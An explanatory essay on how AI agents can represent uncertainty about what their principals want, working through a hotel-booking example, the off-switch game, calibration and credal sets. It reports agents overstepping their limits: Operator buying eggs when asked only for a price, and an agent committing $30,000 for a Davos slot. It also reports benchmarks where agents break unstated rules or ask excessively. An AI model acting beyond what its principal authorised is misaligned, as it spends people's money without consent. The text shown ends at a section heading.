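# How cautious AI agents should represent uncertainty about what their principals want

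## The choice an agent faces when it is unsure what its principal wants

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as browsing websites, running commands, sending messages and spending money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Principals rarely write down everything they want, so an agent often reaches a point where it could go ahead but cannot tell whether its principal would approve. What a cautious agent should do then depends partly on how it represents its uncertainty. Statisticians, decision theorists and AI researchers have developed three main ways to represent this uncertainty: a single probability distribution over what the principal wants, a set of such distributions, and a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated frequency.

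In 2025 a Washington Post journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to the journalist's account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found a dozen for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, and then bought a dozen for $13.19 on the grocery service Instacart. Fees and a tip brought the bill to about $31. The journalist had only wanted to know the price. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI mishaps, lists the case.

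At the checkout page, Operator had four options. It could *act* by buying the eggs, as it did. It could *ask* whether the journalist wanted the eggs at that price, then use the answer to decide for itself. It could *defer* by filling the basket, showing it to the journalist and leaving the decision to them. Or it could *stop* and buy nothing. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, treats abstaining and handing over to a human as actions like any other, so the designer has to score them. The designer can penalise the agent for abstaining, or credit it with the utility of the human's decision.

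OpenAI had given Operator a fixed rule to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible step, but the rule did not trigger. The company told the journalist that it was working on better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default. An agent that always confirms needs no model of its principal, but the journalist also counted Operator's constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. To interrupt only when it is worthwhile, an agent needs some estimate of how unsure it is and how much the answer matters.

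### What the agent may be unsure of

Operator misread its instruction by taking "find" to include "buy". An agent can also understand its instruction correctly but not know how much its principal values the possible results. CBS News, citing the New York Times, described a startup founder who told an agent to secure him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. Most unknown preferences matter less. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the examples of which brand of peanut butter a shopper prefers and whether the shopper would accept a generic product to save $1.

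Value uncertainty is the agent's uncertainty about what its principal wants, including both what the instruction means and how much the outcomes are worth. It differs from uncertainty about facts. Operator reported the wrong total for the eggs, $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees, and knowing the journalist's tastes would not have corrected it. Even an agent that knows someone's values perfectly is not necessarily safe to leave alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot with exactly the right values may still lack a fact that the human has, and so choose a course the human knows to be disastrous.

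The distinction matters because the remedies differ. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), looking things up cannot settle what a person meant, and asking people for facts they may not know tries their patience without helping the agent.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how different gaps in instructions affect current agents. They wrote full instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, then made six further versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions but 12.5% of the time with the goal missing, mostly because they did not finish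 the work. When the context was unclear, they processed more text without succeeding more often, probably because they were searching for the right source.

The tasks with missing constraints are the ones that resemble the eggs example. Agents finished 77.5% of them, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the principal had left unstated. This is partly because the scoring held agents to limits that nobody had told them about. But agents could have asked, and they seldom did. How often they asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in about 10% in the other three.

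Other measurements also show agents asking at the wrong rate. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that agents ranged from asking excessively, in 52% of sessions, to never asking. An agent that asks early may ask about something it would have come across anyway, while one that asks late may do so after steps that nobody can undo. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that write research reports and sorts their responses to a vague query into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. None of the three representations helps an agent that hasn't noticed it, because all of them start from a list of things the principal might want.

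### Rob, Alice and the hotel

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) reduces the problem to one unknown number in an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses at length. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, can book her into an expensive hotel. The booking is worth U to her, where U is between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Rob can also ask Alice about the booking and follow her answer, but the interruption reduces the value of the outcome by c.

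Neth's version leaves out the burden of asking, but without it an agent would have little reason not to ask every time. The benchmark *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for questioning the user, measures how much performance improves per question, and varies how burdensome the agents take a question to be.

The numbers are utilities, not dollars. A utility of zero means Alice would be just as happy with no booking. The variable c is on the same scale, so c = 5 is a twentieth of the difference between the worst hotel and the best. Suppose also that Rob knows the dates, the price and the location, and that the meaning of "book" is clear. Then Rob is unsure only about how much Alice would value the stay.

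The example is a case of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot can carry out its plan, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off. They proved that, under certain conditions, announcing and waiting is never worse than the other two options. They also explain that an agent that maximises its average result and can learn nothing more about its principal will behave the same if it replaces everything it believes about U with the average of U. Once Alice can answer, the spread of U matters as well, because it determines how much her answer is worth.

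Asking and deferring are in general different options. Neth stresses that deferring gives Rob information but also takes a choice away, since Rob can no longer hear a refusal and book anyway. This makes no difference in the hotel example, which assumes that Alice says yes exactly when U is zero or more, that she answers truthfully, and that Rob hears her correctly. A yes therefore shows that booking is at least as good as doing nothing, and a no shows that it is worse. Rob aims only at Alice's utility, so it would follow her answer even if it were free not to. Without those assumptions, the difference can matter. If Rob suspects that Alice misspoke, it may do better by its own estimate to hear her answer and then decide for itself.

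### Expected utility

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. For each action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with a cook who could crack one more egg into an omelette, though the egg may be rotten. Say that a large omelette is worth 10, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0, and that the egg is fresh with probability 0.9. Cracking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Leaving it out gives 6 for certain. The cook should crack the egg, and should do so at any probability of freshness above 0.6. Where the unknown can take any value in a range, as U can, an integral replaces the sum:

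E[U] = ∫ u p(u) du,

where p(u) is the height of the probability curve at the value u.

The encyclopedia divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm that ranks actions by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. One can reject any of these and keep the rest. Advocates of credal sets deny that a single probability function is always available. An agent that wants protection against bad outcomes may accept the probabilities but reject the averaging.

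### One curve, a family of curves, an interval

A point belief about U is a single probability curve over the range from −40 to 60, so it assigns exactly one probability to any claim about U. In Neth's version the curve is flat, so every stretch of ten points has a probability of one in ten, and the probability that U is above 20 is 40%.

Rob may have no good reason to choose that curve over another. Perhaps it has seen Alice choose hotels for work but never for a holiday. It could then keep a family of curves, called a credal set, that contains the flat one and every straight line that tilts towards the low or high values, up to the point where the line touches zero at one end. The probability that U is above 20 now ranges from 16% to 64%, and Rob does not choose a figure within that range. If Rob has data, it can build the family more systematically. Simeone starts from the frequencies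 in past cases and includes every distribution within a given distance of them, which shrinks as the cases accumulate.

A prediction set gives a range of values without a probability curve over them. For U, it might be the interval from −30 to 60, built by a method whose intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time. That frequency is the set's coverage. It is usually an average over all cases and is not guaranteed for Alice in particular. The interval doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, or how far outside it U may fall in the remaining cases. The example's full range, from −40 to 60, is also a prediction set, with 100% coverage.

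### From a representation to a decision

Rob cannot choose an action from these objects alone. It also needs a decision rule, and the same beliefs can lead to opposite actions under different rules. Suppose every cook thinks the egg is fresh with probability 0.9. The cook who maximises expected utility cracks it. A cook who considers only the worst possible outcome leaves it out, because a ruined omelette is worse than a small one. A cook who maximises the utility it can be at least 90% certain of getting cracks the egg, but leaves it out if the required certainty rises to 95%. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) formally defines the decision rule separately from the decision problem. The problem contains a set of distributions and a loss function, and the rule, which the agent has to choose, maps what the agent observes to an action.

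Each way of representing uncertainty is usually paired with a particular decision rule. With a single probability distribution, the agent makes the best response, choosing the action that would be best if the distribution were exactly right. With a credal set, which contains several distributions, it uses maxmin expected utility, choosing the action whose lowest expected utility across those distributions is highest. With a prediction set, it chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. This last rule is tied to value at risk, the utility level that an action reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

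These pairings are conventions, and other rules can be used with the same sets. Minimax regret, for example, picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. It can recommend a booking that a worst-case rule forbids, because it also counts the good stay Alice would miss if the agent didn't book.

For Simeone, the right representation depends on the agent's attitude to risk and on what it knows about its environment. If Rob has reliable frequencies from thousands of similar bookings, and Alice cares about average results over the years, one curve is enough. If she would rather have a minimum that nine bookings in ten will meet, Rob can use an interval without loss, provided he builds it for that purpose. A shortage of records favours a family of curves, though not conclusively, since a Bayesian would weight the curves and average them into one.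 Much of the disagreement among advocates of the three representations is about whether Rob is entitled to those weights. The rest is about whether Alice should want a good average from an assistant.

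## The case for calibrated probabilities and expected utility

An agent that holds a single probability distribution over what its principal wants does not need a separate rule for when to ask. It can treat asking as one of its possible actions and ask when asking has the highest expected utility.

In the hotel example, Rob's distribution for U is flat between −40 and 60. Its average is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the stay is worth between 0 and 60 to her, or 30 on average. If she says no, Rob books nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, minus the loss c from interrupting her. Rob should ask if 18 − c is more than 10, or equivalently if c is below 8.

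That 8 is the value of information, which is how much better Rob expects to do by learning Alice's answer before it decides. It equals the expected loss that her answer prevents. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the booking, and the average loss in that case is 20 points, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

With a different distribution, the same arithmetic gives a different limit on c:

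| What Rob believes about U | Best option without asking | Asking, before its cost | Ask if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from −40 to 60 | Book, worth 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Flat from −10 to 90 | Book, worth 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat from −4 to 6 | Book, worth 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Flat from −60 to 40 | Do nothing, worth 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the second row, an example from Neth, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, so it gains little by checking. In the third row, Rob is as unsure of Alice's answer as in the first, but the stakes are much lower. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 70% would treat the first and third rows alike. In the last row, Rob expects Alice to dislike the hotel, so by asking it may keep a good booking that it would otherwise have dropped.

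Researchers have begun to build language-model agents that use this calculation. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent estimates at each turn how much every candidate question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and acts once no question has a positive net value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that simulates the benefit of acting after an answer and compares it with the benefit of acting now. On ambiguous questions and household planning tasks, the assistant succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than the alternatives, which included models fine-tuned to ask for clarification.

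### Why free information never hurts on average

The hotel calculation is an instance of a general theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof and identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

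Write f(a, e) for the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, multiplied by the expected utility of action a if it does. An agent that doesn't look has to take the same action whatever e is. The best it can achieve is the largest total:

max over a of [ Σₑ f(a, e) ].

An agent that looks first can choose separately for each e, and so achieves the total of the largest values:

Σₑ [ max over a of f(a, e) ].

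The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because an agent that has looked is still free to take the same action every time. For Rob, the numbers are:

| | Alice would say yes | Alice would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The two quantities are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose Rob could only ask Alice whether the stay would be worth more than 45 to her. If she says no, U lies between −40 and 45 and still averages 2.5, so Rob books either way and gains nothing from asking, even though it learns something about her taste.

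The question with the highest value of information is therefore not always the one that reduces uncertainty most. Among questions about whether U exceeds some level, the most informative is whether it exceeds 10, because yes and no are equally likely. Rob would end up with 17.5 on average by asking that question, and with 18 by asking whether U exceeds 0.

Good's theorem assumes that the evidence is free and that getting it doesn't alter the agent's options or utilities. It also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule, and then maximise expected utility. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions.

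### The off-switch game theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game is about deferring to a human rather than asking, the subject of Good's theorem. In the game, the human lets the robot's plan go ahead exactly when U is zero or more, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for the human's decision. They prove that deferring is then never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

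To see why, split the expected utility of acting into gains and losses. The expected gain is E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), and the expected loss is E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). A robot that acts gets the gain minus the loss, while a robot that stops gets nothing. A robot that defers gets the gain alone, because the human blocks every plan that would do harm. Deferring therefore beats acting by the expected loss and beats stopping by the expected gain. Its advantage over the better of the two, which the paper calls Δ, is the smaller of these amounts:

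Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if both signs are possible. In the hotel example, the amounts are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however confident the robot is. A robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan still prefers to wait, though only slightly. But the argument requires the human's decision to depend on U. If Alice answered by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 5, half of 10, and Rob should book without asking.

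### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes approve plans that are bad for them and reject good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first model this with a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, approving with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means a more erratic human. If the robot's distribution for U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

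Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The robot's uncertainty raises Δ, while its confidence that one course is right lowers Δ, because an erratic human will sometimes overrule it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

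Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the particular pattern of errors. Their formula needs only five numbers: the probability that U is zero or more, the averages m₊ and m₋ of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in those two cases. Deferring is then worth

P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × m₊ + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × m₋.

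(The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof uses the correct term.) If Alice errs 10% of the time in both directions, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 15.4 instead of 18. Rob should still defer if doing so has no other drawback, and this holds until her error rate reaches about 31%. The confident Rob, whose distribution runs from −10 to 90, should overrule Alice once she errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

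However, the five-number formula holds only if, on each side of zero, the human is as likely to err about large stakes as about small ones. Suppose Alice answers at random when U is within 10 points of zero and correctly otherwise. She then errs in a twelfth of the cases where U is positive and an eighth of those where it is negative, and the formula gives 15.5 as the value of deferring. The true value is 17.5, because she errs only when the stakes are small. An agent that knows only how often its principal errs may therefore defer too little.

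Both models start from a distribution for U but don't explain where the robot got it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) fills that gap by opening the game with a message in which the human states preferences between pairs of options. Benavoli and colleagues also find it counterintuitive that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility, so they model the human's choices as noisy instead.

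The running example is a person's taste in risotto, where recipes differ only in the amount of butter. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that each describe one way the person's enjoyment could vary with the butter. Each stated preference makes the curves that contradict it less likely. The robot then compares a new recipe with the person's usual one, and can cook it, drop it or let the person decide. Deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and the person chooses perfectly, and never optimal if the robot is certain and the person makes errors. When the robot is uncertain and the person makes errors, whether to defer depends on how uncertain the robot is and how error-prone the person is.

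Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best guess at the curve never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution over curves did defer, and the choice among three methods of computing it made little difference. So the case for a point belief, which keeps the whole distribution, does not extend to a point estimate.

Their model also exposes a gap in the hotel arithmetic. Comparisons show how a person ranks options but not how much they prefer one to another. A robot that learns only from comparisons has no natural unit for the penalty for asking a question, so Benavoli and colleagues have to define that penalty relative to the value of the person's usual option. Rob can compare c with 8 only if it has learned from another source how much an interruption bothers Alice.

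### What calibration guarantees

All these results judge the agent's choices by its own probabilities. Rob expects to do best by asking, but its distribution may be wrong. Calibration is the condition that ties the probabilities to what happens. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, define it for an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0) by

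E[y | p] = p.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days when they forecast a 20% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the rest. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will make the right choice on 80% of days, and no other way of responding to the two forecasts would do better.

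That holds in general. Whatever the decision and whatever the utilities, the best response to a calibrated forecast does at least as well, on average, as any other rule that uses only the forecast. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, describe this as well known, and the proof is short. Let the forecast f be a list of probabilities for the possible values of U, and let Y record which value turned out to be true. Let u(a, f) be the expected utility of action a if f is exactly right. Take any rule r that turns forecasts into actions, and write b for the best response. Then

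E[u(r(f), Y)] = E[u(r(f), f)] ≤ E[u(b(f), f)] = E[u(b(f), Y)].

The first step groups together all cases with the same forecast, so the rule r takes the same action throughout each group. Because the forecast is calibrated, each value of U occurs in these cases as often as f predicts, so the action's average utility equals the expected utility calculated from f. This relies on expected utility being a weighted sum of the probabilities. The inequality holds because b by definition picks the best action for each forecast. The last step repeats the first with b in place of r.

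In the proof, asking is an ordinary action, worth U − c when U is zero or more and −c when U is negative. So if Rob's forecasts are calibrated, no policy for booking, asking or doing nothing based on them will serve Rob's principals better on average than maximizing expected utility. This includes policies that add a safety margin to every forecast and policies that always ask.

The converse is also true, so a forecast is calibrated if and only if the best response to it has no swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret, which Bairaktari and colleagues use to measure the harm from bad forecasts, is how much a decision maker would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took the first, such as asking whenever it had booked. The proof above rules out a wider class of improvements than these swaps. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) points out that swap regret has to treat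 two forecasts alike if they led to the same action. A rule that works directly from the forecasts could book at 95% and ask at 70%, even if the best response was to book at both.

Calibrated forecasts also suit principals with different utilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people who weigh errors differently from the model can apply their own losses to the same probabilities. An assistant with many users can keep one forecaster and change only the utilities for each user.

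The guarantee applies only to decision rules that use the forecast alone. If 60% of all users like the hotels that Rob proposes, a forecast of 60% for everyone is calibrated, but it ignores how Alice differs from other users. Hullman and colleagues show that someone with private information can do worse by trusting a calibrated forecast over what they know, and that the loss is greatest when the private information determines the outcome and the forecast's inputs contain no information about it. Alice is often close to that position when the forecast is about her own preferences, which is why her answer can be so valuable.

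According to Kiyani and colleagues, the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, but a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious agent to trust its forecasts. Current agents are not yet well calibrated. In the tests in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, their stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

### Declining to answer, and handing over to someone better

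When every mistake is equally bad, the calculation reduces to a threshold on confidence. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for programs that sort items into classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a loss of c. If the program gives the likeliest class a probability of p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so declining is better when p is below 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form and lets c vary from case to case.

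With two classes and c = 0.2, the program answers if it gives either class a probability above 80%, and declines otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, since it answers in both cases. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate only near the threshold.

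Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, regardless of who takes it or how well they handle it. An agent that hands a decision to a person should also consider whether that person is likely to get it right. Research on learning to defer models the person's performance explicitly, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that this distinguishes it from work on abstention alone. If the agent is right with probability p and the person with probability q, the expected losses from keeping the case and handing it over are 1 − p and 1 − q. The agent should hand over when q is greater than p. If handing over carries an additional penalty, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that q − p must exceed that penalty.

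The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an agent is 55% sure in one case, where the person would be right half the time, and 90% sure in another, where the person would be right 99% of the time. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the agent hands over the first case and keeps the second. If handing over carries no penalty, it should do the reverse. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the ambiguity that matters as the kind that "favors the expert".

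When the uncertainty is about values, the person is usually the principal, and q is high. Few agents will know better than Alice whether she enjoys a rooftop pool. But she may well be less reliable than the agent on a question of fact, such as whether a visa rule has changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to people whose accuracy varies over time, which would cover someone who reads requests carefully before approving them in the morning but barely reads them by evening.

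In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the part of such a system that answers together with the part that hands over, so that the program can concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. This is better than estimating p and q separately and comparing them, because they show that a program trained in isolation cannot adapt to the person's strengths and weaknesses.

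Even when an agent chooses correctly between making a decision itself and handing it to its principal, the decision may not use everything the two of them know. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the machine sees one feature of a case and the human sees another. Each is right half the time, so every way of dividing the cases between them is also right half the time. A machine that asks for the human's feature and combines it with its own does better. Similarly, an agent may know which hotels are noisy while its principal knows how lightly they sleep. Asking the principal about their sleep then works better than leaving the choice of hotel to them.

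### Putting the caution in the utilities

Critics of expected utility say it makes an agent reckless. If asking Alice would reduce utility by more than 8, Rob books the hotel despite a 40% chance that she would rather it hadn't, because booking has positive expected utility. An agent with access to bank accounts or medical records might accept a small chance of disaster for the same reason.

Defenders of expected utility reply that an agent that does this has the wrong utilities. Suppose a plan brings a gain G if the principal approves of it and a loss L if not. Acting beats doing nothing only when the probability of approval is above L / (L + G). That threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 99% if the loss is 99 times as large. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor looking at a skin lesion that is more likely to be psoriasis than melanoma. The doctor can go on believing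 it is probably psoriasis and may still be right to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma would do much more harm.

Suppose the hotel example also includes a 1% chance that the payment would leave Alice unable to cover her rent, an outcome worth −1,000, and that U is otherwise distributed as before. Booking is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so Rob will no longer book without asking. Alice would refuse in the disastrous case, so asking is worth 0.99 × 18 = 17.82 before subtracting the utility lost by asking. Rob will now ask whenever that loss is below 17.82, where previously the limit was 8. Utilities also need not be proportional to money. For the founder whose agent bought a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos, losing the last dollars of that bill presumably hurt far more than losing the first.

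Making the agent's beliefs more pessimistic instead would have side effects, because the agent uses the same beliefs for many decisions and pessimism isn't cautious in all of them. Exaggerating the chance that Alice dislikes a hotel would make Rob slower to book a room there, but also quicker to cancel one she already has. Rob's forecasts would also stop being calibrated, so the guarantee for best responses would no longer apply.

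Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined a version of this mistake in which a designer programs a robot to treat its evidence about customers' preferences as noisier than it is, so that it will defer more readily. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less valuable to its customers, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The philosopher Adam Elga argues more generally that agents should have definite probabilities, because an agent without them can turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.

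Some harms may seem too serious to trade for any amount of convenience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes ranking outcomes first by whether the agent obeys an instruction to shut down, and only then by how well it does its task. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disobedience. This still places the caution in the utilities, but it gives up standard expected utility theory's assumption that enough of one good can outweigh any other. It would also be hard to extend to everyday harms. Nearly every action carries some tiny chance of injury, and an agent that ranked injury first would let differences in that chance decide everything it did.

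With finite losses, the agent needs a trustworthy probability for the disaster, but disasters are rare, so it may have few past cases to learn from. If the chance that the booking leaves Alice unable to pay her rent is 0.1% instead of 1%, booking is worth 8.99 again. If asking her costs 10, Rob should ask when the chance is 1% and book without asking when it is 0.1%, but he could barely tell the two apart from a few hundred past bookings.

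## The case for sets of probabilities and worst-case expected utility

If Rob cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, it could keep both probabilities. The best-known argument for allowing this comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can bet on the colour of one marble drawn from the urn, for a fixed prize.

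| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Each time they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. But no single probability distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, then preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Changing the utilities doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either the same prize or nothing.

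A player who treats every mix of blue and yellow as possible, and judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning, makes these choices. The lowest chance is 1/3 for bet I against 0 for bet II, and 2/3 for bet IV against 1/3 for bet III.

This doesn't show that the choices are wise. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers had generally thought, and an explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that doesn't use credal sets. In everyday life, people who offer a bet often have an advantage over the person they offer it to, so avoiding odds that someone else could rig is a sensible habit. A player who has a single probability distribution but suspects rigging could make the same choices as Ellsberg's players.

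Ignorance provides a stronger argument. The usual way to express ignorance with one distribution is a flat curve, but Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that a curve that is flat for some quantity is not flat for its reciprocal. Suppose Rob knows only that an hour of Alice's time is worth between $10 and $100 to her. A flat curve over that range gives a 56% probability that an hour is worth more than $50. Rob could also describe the trade-off as the time Alice would spend to save a dollar, which is between 0.01 and 0.1 hours. A flat curve over that range gives the same claim a probability of 11%.

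The choice of curve can reverse a decision. Under the first curve, an hour of Alice's time is worth $55 on average, so Rob should pay $50 for a taxi that saves her an hour. Under the second, it is worth about $26, so Rob shouldn't. A Bayesian would reply that Rob is never that ignorant, because it knows roughly what people earn and what they pay to save time. An advocate of credal sets would have Rob keep both curves until it has learned enough to drop one.

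### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the theory behind this kind of choice in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). If C is the credal set, the value of an action a is

V(a) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(a)],

and the agent takes the action with the highest V.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from conditions on a person's preferences. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if by applying maxmin to some credal set. Most of the conditions are the same as in expected utility theory. For example, the person can rank any two options and never prefers an option that does worse whatever happens. The two theories differ on two conditions.

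Expected utility theory requires independence, which means that someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Ellsberg's players violate this condition. They prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue. If a fair coin decides whether they get their chosen bet or a bet on yellow, their probability of winning is between 1/6 and 1/2 if they chose red, but exactly 1/3 if they chose blue, because blue and yellow together always make up 60 marbles. The coin toss reverses their preference because yellow makes up for any shortage of blue. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h has the same value whatever happens, so that it cannot hedge anything.

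A further condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. A bet on blue might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on yellow, but a coin toss between the two bets wins with probability 1/3.

Maxmin also guarantees a minimum expected utility. If the credal set includes the true distribution, the chosen action's expected utility is at least V, its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Including the true distribution is less demanding than calibration, which requires forecasts to match the frequencies of what happens. But the agent gets only this minimum, with no assurance that it chose the best action.

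This solves Rob's problem with the rent. Suppose Rob's credal set includes every chance of disaster from 0.1% to 1%, and asking reduces the payoff by 10. In the worst case, booking is worth −0.1 and asking is worth 7.82, so Rob asks, without needing to know where in the range the true chance lies. But the decision depends only on the top of the range, and someone still had to set that at 1%.

### The hotel with a family of curves

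Suppose Rob is confident that the curve for U is flat and 100 points wide, but not about where it lies. The curve runs from −40 + m to 60 + m, where m can be anything from −k to k. A larger k means more doubt. (This family is easier to calculate with than the tilted lines used earlier.)

For a given m, booking is worth 10 + m. Alice says yes with probability (60 + m)/100, and the stay is then worth (60 + m)/2 on average, so asking is worth (60 + m)²/200 − c. Both figures are lowest when m = −k. For k up to 60, a maxmin Rob therefore asks when

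c < (60 − k)²/200 − max(10 − k, 0).

| k | Booking, at worst | Asking before its cost, at worst | Ask if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | −20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

As k rises to 10, booking loses value faster than asking does, so Rob will accept a higher cost to ask. Above 10, Rob would no longer book without asking, so the alternative to asking is to do nothing. Asking keeps losing value because Alice refuses more often in the worst case, until at k = 60 she always refuses and the question only bothers her. A maxmin agent therefore consults its principal when its doubt is moderate, but is useless to them when its doubt is great, because it neither acts nor asks. If c is 10, for example, Rob books without asking when k is below about 4.7, asks when k is between 4.7 and 15.3, and does nothing when k is higher.

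In this example the lowest curve is the worst for every option, so Rob acts as if it believed that curve. With k = 20, for instance, it behaves like the earlier Rob whose single curve ran from −60 to 40. For a credal set to produce behaviour that no single distribution can, different members must be worst for different options. That happens with the urn, where bet II does worst with no blue marbles and bet III with no yellow ones.

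### Other rules for the same set

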